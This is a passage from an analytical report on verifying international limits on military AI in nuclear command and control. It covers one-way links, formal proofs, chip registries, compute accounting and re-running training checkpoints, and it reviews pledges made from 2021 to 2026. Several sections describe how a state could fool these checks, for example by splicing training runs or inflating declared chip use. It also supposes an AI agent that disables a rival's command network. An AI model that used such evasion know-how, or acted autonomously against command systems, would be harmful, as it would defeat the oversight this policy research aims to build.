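2. Brenia installs the link, and inspectors confirm that the receiving end can't transmit.
3. They close the cabinet with a seal that shows any later opening, as the IAEA does with containers of nuclear material.
4. On later visits they check the seal and do not need to read any of the messages.

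This reveals little, and Brenia could not quietly undo it in two minutes. It would support a rule that no model may send an order to the missiles. A one-way link from the launch network to the model's computer would let the model monitor the missiles but not command them. Arland would still need some assurance that there was no second cable, radio link or shared maintenance laptop. Disconnecting a network does not fully isolate it. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant after portable drives apparently carried it to isolated computers.

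The rule against any model between sensor and recommendation is much harder to check this way. Brenia could arrange its links so that data leave the warning centre but nothing comes back from office networks. This would prevent a model elsewhere from sending summaries directly to the bunker. But the centre needs radar data, intelligence and software updates, and each requires a way in. The arrangement also wouldn't affect a server already inside or stop the general from reading a summary on paper.

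### Proofs for small components

Engineers can also use formal verification, in which they write down a model of the software and a precise requirement, then prove mathematically that the software meets the requirement for every input the assumptions allow. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. Fishberg, who divides AI in nuclear command into levels, thinks strong proofs are possible for programs that add machine learning to the processing of numerical sensor data, though the research is young. He sees much weaker guarantees for programs that summarise information or recommend a strategy.

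An engineer might prove that an alarm program never reports an attack unless two different sensors have passed set thresholds. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact requirement that a half-page summary should not mislead a tired general. Fishberg also stresses that a proof guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false. A proof that the Soviet warning program responded correctly to bright flashes would have been valid before the false alarm of September 1983, but sunlight on clouds would still have set the program off.

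Proofs could still make the hardware checks more useful. Brenia could route all incoming radar messages through a small program that accepts only numbers in fixed fields, such as time, position and speed, and rejects everything else. Proving that the program does this for every possible message is realistic if it is only a few hundred lines long. The program would block a model's written summary, but not false numbers. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the program in the sealed cabinet was the one in the proof. If Brenia replaced a sensor, it would need to check only that the new one met the proof's stated assumptions, because the rest of the proof would remain valid.

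### Partial verification

Supporters of a rule could reply that arms control has never required certainty. New START inspectors looked at only a few missiles a year, and neither side could count the other's stored warheads. Daley accepts that monitoring AI will leave doubts and wants governments to state them openly. The general point is right, because demanding perfect verification would have ruled out nearly every treaty described so far.

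But partial verification of missiles worked partly because a few hidden warheads changed little, and a large hidden force would have taken years to build, with a growing risk of discovery. Brenia, by contrast, completes its violation as soon as it switches on one server.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for honest behaviour shows why this matters. The chance that a round of secret work succeeds, λ, was 0.2 in the missile example. For installing a model that already exists, λ is close to 1 and the cost of the work, k, is close to 0. The condition then becomes S ≥ G, where S is what the agreement saves the two sides and G is what the cheating side gains. The chance of detection, τ, no longer affects the condition. If the agreement saves the two sides 50, as in the earlier example, Brenia keeps the rule when the model is worth less than 50 to it and breaks the rule when the model is worth more,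 however good the inspectors are.

The formula somewhat exaggerates the problem because it assumes the contest ends when the secret work succeeds. A defector could expose the server after a year, and Arland could still respond. But the result shows that such a rule's success depends mostly on how much governments want what it forbids. Few leaders seem to want a machine that can order a nuclear launch, and sealed one-way links could give a rival some evidence that a particular computer cannot send such an order.

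The half-page summary is more tempting. Ford argues that well-designed decision support could help a President weigh more options, and their consequences, in the few minutes he has to decide. If Brenia's generals agree with Ford, they will want to keep their server, and Arland has no reliable way to find it.

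## Counting chips and checking computations as a substitute

Arland has no reliable way to find Brenia's model, but the model can't run without chips. Unlike model weights, chips can't be easily copied and have to be made in a factory. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. Some researchers therefore propose verifying compute, the processing power used to train and run models, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. They have worked mainly on verifying the training of very large models, so it is uncertain how much their methods could reveal about one server in a bunker.

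### The comparison with nuclear treaties

Baker did his 2023 study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He found no earlier work that looked closely at what AI negotiators could learn from nuclear verification. He examined non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet nuclear arms limits and nuclear test bans. Test bans rely mostly on distant sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of about 300 stations that pick up tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty has never entered into force.

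For each type, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, but few states had seriously tested them. Neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have tried to keep forces far above the agreed limits, and Baker knew of no country that had tried to build a secret nuclear-fuel plant while applying the Additional Protocol. Assessments under the protocol can also be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared material.

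Baker is hopeful about verifying AI agreements, but only for training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and he assumes that each chip contains a mechanism to help inspectors, such as a log that shows any tampering. Under those conditions, he argues, the objections about secrecy, cost and law would be no worse than those governments overcame in the nuclear case. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, provided that consumer chips cannot be used to get around the rules.

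To prepare, Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and that governments start with a small, incomplete system they can expand later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. This history shows that governments will sometimes accept intrusive inspections once they are used to milder ones, but it isn't evidence that the checks on chips would work, a question Baker leaves to technical research.

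### Finding the chips

In 2025 Baker returned to the subject with a larger group. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not gone through peer review, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Does the state have large numbers of chips that it has not declared?
2. Have its declared chips done any large job that it left out of its declarations?
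3. Did the declared jobs happen as described?
4. Do the models, data and code in those jobs comply with the rule?

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as good as its weakest check. A large job here means one that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

Answering the first question requires a chip registry, which lists each chip's identity, owner and location from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see the chips. If Brenia had registered a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Chips sold before the registry began are harder to register because someone has to trace them. A registry would also have to cover every country that makes advanced chips, including China.

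Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a state might not need a single conspicuous building. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay. Future chips might also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. This fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place.

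Searching for buildings can still help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists 12 methods and sorts them partly by whether they need the suspect's permission. One is energy monitoring, since a data centre that draws more power than its declared work requires may be doing undeclared work. Another is inspecting chip factories, mainly to confirm that new chips contain the monitoring features a treaty requires.

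### Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can draw up a balance like the one for plutonium. Suppose that Brenia has 20,000 chips in a declared data centre, and that its treaty with Arland bans any undeclared training run of more than 300,000 chip-days. A chip-day is one chip working for one day. Over 100 days the account might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-days |
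|---|---|
| Capacity of the data centre | 2,000,000 |
| Declared training run | − 1,000,000 |
| Declared use of finished models | − 900,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained amount is too small to hide a banned run, but only if the other entries are right. Brenia could exaggerate how much chip time its declared work took. If an efficient program could have finished the declared training run in 600,000 chip-days, Brenia would have another 400,000 to use secretly. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the programming.

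Power meters would give inspectors some independent evidence, but power use is related to computation in complicated ways, and a cheat could declare a program full of useless operations to explain the extra power use. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips for trusted computers to compare with the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre to capture all of this traffic.

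Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction, in which inspectors would allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones between groups. Chips training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, while a finished model answering questions sends out only text. The groups could therefore run finished models but could not efficiently join in a large training run. The inspectors would not need to read any code.

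### Re-running a sample

To find out whether a declared training run happened as described, inspectors can repeat parts of it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides use a random procedure that both can verify to set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. This makes it harder for Brenia to invent a convenient history afterwards.
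2. Brenia gives Arland the hash of each checkpoint as it saves it. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but Brenia can't later substitute a different file.
3. Arland chooses some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. In a data centre that both sides trust, computers load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
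5. Only the result, pass or fail, leaves the building.

Suppose Brenia's million chip-days of training consist of 10,000 segments, and Brenia has falsified 200 of them to hide its use of banned data. A randomly chosen segment has a 98 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that 150 random checks find no false segments is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent. Arland therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Repeating the 150 segments takes 15,000 chip-days, which 500 chips could do in a month. If the run were ten times as long and still 2 per cent false, 150 checks would give Arland the same chance of catching a false segment.

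Brenia could falsify much less by joining the first half of one genuine training run to the second half of another, so that only the segment at the join was false. The same 150 checks would then have a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computation to every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. Another test relies on models' tendency to memorise their most recent training data best. If the model shows no sign of having memorised the data that Brenia says it was just trained on, the record is suspicious.

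Rerunning the computation would not expose every forgery. Brenia could submit a "training" program that secretly copies finished weights hidden in the data, and Arland's computers would reproduce the result, so inspectors would have to examine the code as well. An honest record may also fail to match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences into long calculations. If Arland allows for these differences, it has to be sure that the allowance is too small to hide cheating. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would be enough to rule out forgery.

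### What is ready

The table combines the estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024 with those of Baker and colleagues from July 2025.

| Method | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Visits to data centres, with chip counts and cameras | Governments have to allow them; they could then start at once |
| Staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Relatively little preparation |
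| A secure monitoring processor beside existing chips | Probably less than two years to design and test one version |
| Re-running samples of training | Both sides need a data centre they trust and better tests for forgery |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Researchers need better models of chip use; close monitoring could take millions of devices |
| Security features inside the chips | Designers need to make them much harder to defeat, and owners may have to replace existing chips |

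Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they studied to need years of research, though simple versions of some exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used chips' security features in a pilot project to test a model without exposing confidential information. Such features might stop an ordinary thief, but a state can take apart chips that it owns. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

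A shared data centre is also difficult, although it needs far fewer chips. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, Arland would supply and protect the computers, and Brenia would guard the building and control what information left it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Funding for this research has been small by the industry's standards. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure monitoring hardware, and another $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware methods.

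### Who would do the inspecting

At the Alva Myrdal Centre's two-day event in April 2026, research teams searched the centre's treaty database for lessons about AI inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted their 99 compliance mechanisms by whether inspections were carried out by the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty created or an existing one. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

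Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. That might avoid the reluctance that has left challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention unused, though a state could still dispute the reading or refuse to admit inspectors. Staffing the inspectorate would also be difficult, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

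Two claims by Andersson Sundén and colleagues need qualifying. They say that AI is harder to inspect because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Phosgene would be a fairer comparison because it does have civilian uses, which chemical inspectors have dealt with since 1997. They also report that, in their data, every promise not to interfere with national technical means comes from a bilateral treaty. But Article XV of the CFE Treaty, which 22 states signed, contains such a promise, so the data must omit either the treaty or the clause.

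A companion study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gives 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors have
- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether inspections start automatically
- provisions on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

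Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and Open Skies 36. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were so many exceptions that they think the politics of each negotiation often mattered more than how dangerous the weapons were.

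The scores are a better measure of how elaborate a verification system is than of whether it is adequate. The Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers enter any station at any time, scored 17, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to start with reporting duties and agreed triggers for closer checks, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to obtain. Their expectation is plausible, but it rests more on their judgement about AI than on the scores.

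### Daley's warnings and the replies

In August 2026, Daley examined a modest version of the proposal in War on the Rocks. The United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size and let each other monitor it, without promising to limit anything. Each would gain some warning of what the other was building. This could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last, but a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

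Even then, he fears the same spiral of secrecy and suspicion that would trouble inspectors at Brenia's warning centre. China, for example, might withhold records of power use and chip failures because they would show how fast its laboratories work and how reliable its computers are. Opponents of the agreement in Washington could then cite the missing records to demand more access.

Daley also doubts that a limit based on computing power would stay meaningful. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given model every year, a run that needs 300,000 chip-days today will need 37,500 in three years, which would fit easily within the 100,000 unexplained chip-days in Brenia's account. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. And if inspectors discover a banned run only after someone has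 copied the model, they are too late to prevent it.

Baker's comparison partly answers the concern about secrecy, since inspectors managed to count warheads under covers that hid the design. The shared data centre uses the same principle, because a few hundred pass-or-fail results contain very little information about a model. The answer is weaker for continuous records of power and network traffic, which an analyst can combine with other sources. It is weakest for Scher and Thiergart's suggestion that governments make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access, which is what Daley expects governments to resist.

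The ageing limit is less disputed. Baker and colleagues accept that violations will become easier as chips and methods improve, and that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They want verification to cover the newest models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences.

Daley's remedy for the political problem is to test the methods jointly before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for the test ban. He thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles and could begin unofficially. Joint tests would at least give negotiators agreed error rates.

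### The server in the bunker

Brenia's warning centre is a much harder case than a data centre full of chips. If its server has four advanced chips, they provide 400 chip-days in 100 days, a 250th of the unexplained amount in the data centre's account. If those four were missing from a registry of a million, inspectors would have to check about 530,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Brenia might also have bought them before the registry began.

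Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose the installation of a finished model than the development of a new one, because one administrator can install a model alone. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names and the one for Google's Gemini has 1,254, so a secret project on that scale would involve many people who might talk.

Baker and colleagues left small-scale use out of their main proposal, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They mention limits on military models as a possible rule, but add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow applications. A program that condenses warning reports into half a page is a narrow application. If Brenia fine-tuned a model for the job on 64 chips for ten days, it would use 640 chip-days, far below the treaty's limit of 300,000.

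They do see a possible way to control small uses of the most advanced models. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could read them, and every use would then leave a record. This would have to happen before anyone made an unprotected copy, so it is too late for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can already download. ChatBIT began as such a model, and a ban on all further large training runs would not remove existing copies of it.

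Hardware could in theory enforce a rule directly on the server. Engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. But Brenia would then depend on a rival's permission to process its missile warnings, or at least on a mechanism the rival might learn to sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the owner issues the permissions and the other side only watches. Arland could then no longer withhold permission, but it would still learn when the warning centre's computers were running. A fault in the mechanism could also still shut those computers down during an attack.

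Governments would probably open commercial data centres long before they let anyone inspect such a computer, much as the nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA civilian plants but not weapons material. Even START I, which had extensive inspections, let each side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, because neither would risk those forces for the treaty. The case for exempting a warning centre would be at least as strong, and Arland would then be unable to check the computers during a crisis, when their summaries mattered most.

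## Pledges, channels and proposed rules for military AI, 2021–2026

Since 2021, rival governments have mostly issued statements about military AI, and in autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These steps are easy to take and need no inspectors. Rivals can learn from them what a government is willing to promise in public, but so far they have learned almost nothing about the software in its command centres. No two rival governments have publicly agreed to count each other's AI chips or re-run each other's computations.

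### Promises of human control, 2021–2025

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. China called for weapons to stay under human control and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It listed several dangers, including "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", as quoted in a War on the Rocks article (2026). American officials could see from the paper which risks Beijing was ready to acknowledge, but China gave no information about its own army's systems.

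The United States, Britain and France made a more precise commitment at the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a model that summarises warnings for a president informs his decision without making it. In February 2023 the United States put nearly the same promise into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, released with other states that November, left it out. A conference in Seoul in September 2024 revived the promise in a non-binding text that about sixty states endorsed, including the United States but not China.

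More than fifty states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed the American declaration by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but its endorsers agreed, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, teach its users about automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They also agreed to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, and each state decides what is appropriate. A foreign officer might therefore learn which office approves a model but not how the model performed in tests.

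Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. This was progress, because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in May 2024, had apparently not touched on nuclear decisions. But the statement covers only the decision itself, so both governments could comply fully even if models wrote every report used to make it.

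In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep human control over these systems and to publish policies that affirm it. Well over 100 states voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The resolution is not binding, but if nuclear-armed states followed it, their rivals could at least compare their later conduct with a published policy.

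The Non-Proliferation Treaty's next review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, as the reviews of 2015 and 2022 had. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, it failed even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Governments therefore missed a chance to adopt common wording on AI in nuclear command. The failure is weak evidence of their views on AI, because they also failed to agree on far older issues.

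### The September channel

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi visited the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI with an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to then discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

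On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi, standing beside him, said that AI development should always be under human control.

Both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same two items but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither account defines an incident, names the office at each end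 of the channel or sets a deadline for a message. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The United States and Russia have extended an existing channel to a new subject before. In 2013 they began using their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the American election. That message was a complaint about Russia's conduct. Governments would also have to use an AI channel to admit that their own systems had gone wrong, which they find much harder.

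Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work, and the Treasury Secretary has led the talks.

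In a speech in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump had told reporters after the September summit that a country in the lead does not open up to the other, and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These positions are compatible only if the countries can share testing practices without revealing much about the models themselves. That may be possible, since many companies already publish some of their methods.

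### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, and his remarks are the main source for it. He described it in three ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report:

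- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would apply to a program that chooses a patrol boat's route. The other two would apply only to a large action, such as a missile attack. Bessent did not explain what makes an action major.

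The two governments did not put any of this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In his reported remarks on AI, Xi did not mention military decisions, and he described what the two countries should do, which is weaker than a record of what they had agreed.

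Bessent's account may still be right, since leaders often agree on things orally and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include military use. But a Chinese official who wanted to hold Washington to the understanding would have to quote a television interview, and an American official would have even less to quote to Beijing. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

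Small differences in wording determine whether a pledge covers uses of AI such as a model that orders a launch, a model that summarizes warnings for a duty general (like the one in Brenia's bunker), or an AI agent that disables a rival's command network.

| Wording | Model orders a nuclear launch | Model summarises warnings | AI agent disables a command network |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022: human involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Ruled out | Allowed only with a person involved | Probably not covered |
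| Biden and Xi, 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Ruled out | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bessent's narrower account, 2026: a human involved in every major military operation | Ruled out | Not covered | Ruled out without a person, if the attack counts as major |
| Xi, 2026: AI always under human control | Ruled out | Unclear | Ruled out if no person controls the agent |

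Every version rules out the case in the first column. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally renounced one. The use in the middle column is the most likely to spread, and only the oldest wording clearly covers it.

Bessent's version also requires only that "a human being" be involved, so an officer who approves a target every 45 seconds would satisfy it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

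Trump, Xi and Putin also issued their three-power declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on the United Nations, oil products, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention AI. The dialogue could cover it, because a false warning from a model is a nuclear risk, but the declaration does not require anyone to raise it. China also does not seem to want the dialogue to grow into negotiations on limits. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's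 arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.

### The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons

Two days later, early on Saturday 21 November, the CCW's review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Governments had discussed these weapons for more than a decade. Before the conference, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be legally binding.

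Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed binding negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

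Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference compromised by replacing it with "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group will now develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and the instrument might still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The three opponents could not block the call there because that committee votes by majority.

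Even a binding protocol might do little about language models in command systems, because it would cover weapons that select and attack targets themselves. When a model ranks targets, an officer still has to approve them, and a model that summarises missile warnings selects no targets. The mandate also includes no duty to declare anything, so it does not yet reduce opacity. If the experts later add reporting on how states test and supervise autonomous weapons, foreign officers could learn something about the software that controls those weapons.

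### Why governments wait

Perry World House lists several obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, including the pace of technical change, the role of private companies, and states' desire to keep their freedom of action while they are still adopting a technology. For the last obstacle, it cites Justin Key Canfil's article *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026).

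An invented example shows how opacity could make waiting attractive. Suppose Arland and Brenia could both ban language models from their command systems. Without a ban, the country whose models turn out better gains 40, and the other, which faces a faster and more confident enemy, loses 60. If each thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, each expects to lose 10 on average (half of 40 minus half of 60), so both should sign. But if each privately believes it has a 70 per cent chance of being ahead, each expects to gain 10 (28 minus 18), and both refuse.

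Arland and Brenia can't both be right, because their chances should add up to 100 per cent. Neither can see the other's programme, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Waiting for better information would not help them reach an agreement either, because once it becomes clear that Arland is ahead, only Brenia will want the ban. In this example, the best time to sign is while both sides know they are uncertain about who is ahead.

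Trump's remarks in September are close to the second case. He said the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", added that some people said two years, and gave the lead as his reason for not opening up. These estimates were for AI in general, and a lead in commercial models does not necessarily give an army better command software. China may see its own position just as favourably in the military uses that matter to it.

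Perry World House thinks the obstacles are real but often overstated. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, through training and doctrine, so how fast companies release models matters less than it seems. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origin, because some testing standards are already public and negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The second argument is stronger. Doctrine does change slowly, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how fast an armed force can arrange to replace one model with another, and staff can use a model daily to draft reports long before anyone writes doctrine for it.

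### Confidence-building or binding limits

The War on the Rocks article argues for confidence-building measures first, on the grounds that great powers have little appetite for new arms control treaties and that AI makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have. Both sides can accept a dialogue and an incident channel because neither measure restrains their research or changes the balance of power between them. The article also acknowledges that such measures usually lack verification, that the talks can become an end in themselves, and that a government can easily drop the measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document.

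In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of accountability. He proposes that the main nuclear-armed states formally commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would do more for human control than the wording of most pledges could, since a president with hours to decide has time to ask where a summary came from.

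The fate of the promise about "informing" nuclear decisions supports Kimball. The United States could drop it between February and November 2023 because the text was non-binding and still a draft. A government that wanted to drop such a promise from a treaty would have to withdraw openly or persuade the other parties to amend the treaty, and either step would warn its rivals. But a treaty would not make it easier to see inside a warning centre. Its main advantages would be domestic. Lawyers and commanders would have to turn the promise into regulations, which an officer could cite if told to skip a check.

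A moratorium on advanced models in NC3 would go further than a commitment to human control, because it would keep the models out of nuclear command systems altogether, for a fixed period or until engineers can test them properly. One advantage is that it would cover the warning summary. A moratorium agreed between rivals would have the same problems of definition and detection as Arland and Brenia's ban, but a unilateral one would not depend on inspection. A government that thinks today's models are too unreliable for nuclear warnings has a reason to keep them out whatever its rivals do, though the rivals would have only its word that it had done so.

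Other governments refuse limits because they think they would give up too much or that nobody could check compliance. Trump objects mainly for the first reason. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that could stifle the technology, according to VOA, and has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. China supports human control in principle but argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, by which it means measures such as the American restrictions on chip exports.

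The objection that compliance can't be verified is more limited than the objection that an agreement would mean giving up a military advantage. Verification matters little for a promise that each side would keep for its own safety, such as not letting software launch missiles. Better inspection might eventually satisfy a government that fears cheating, but it would not persuade one that expects to win the race.

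### Red lines, hotlines and firebreaks

The most specific proposals of 2026 came from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes papers by two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both were concerned that an AI system from one country could interfere with the other's nuclear command network, leaving that government minutes to decide whether this was an attack.

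Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang similarly proposed that AI must not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare systems should also be protected. These rules explicitly cover the agent in the table's last column, which no official statement does. They have one practical advantage over a rule about advice to commanders, because the victim of a cyberattack may detect the attack, though it would still struggle to establish whether a person had ordered it.

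Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. This would fill the gap that SIPRI identified in 2025. A definition is a practical place to start because negotiators can work on it without revealing any system. They could agree, for instance, that a person must have seen at least one source other than the model's summary and had a stated minimum time to consider it.

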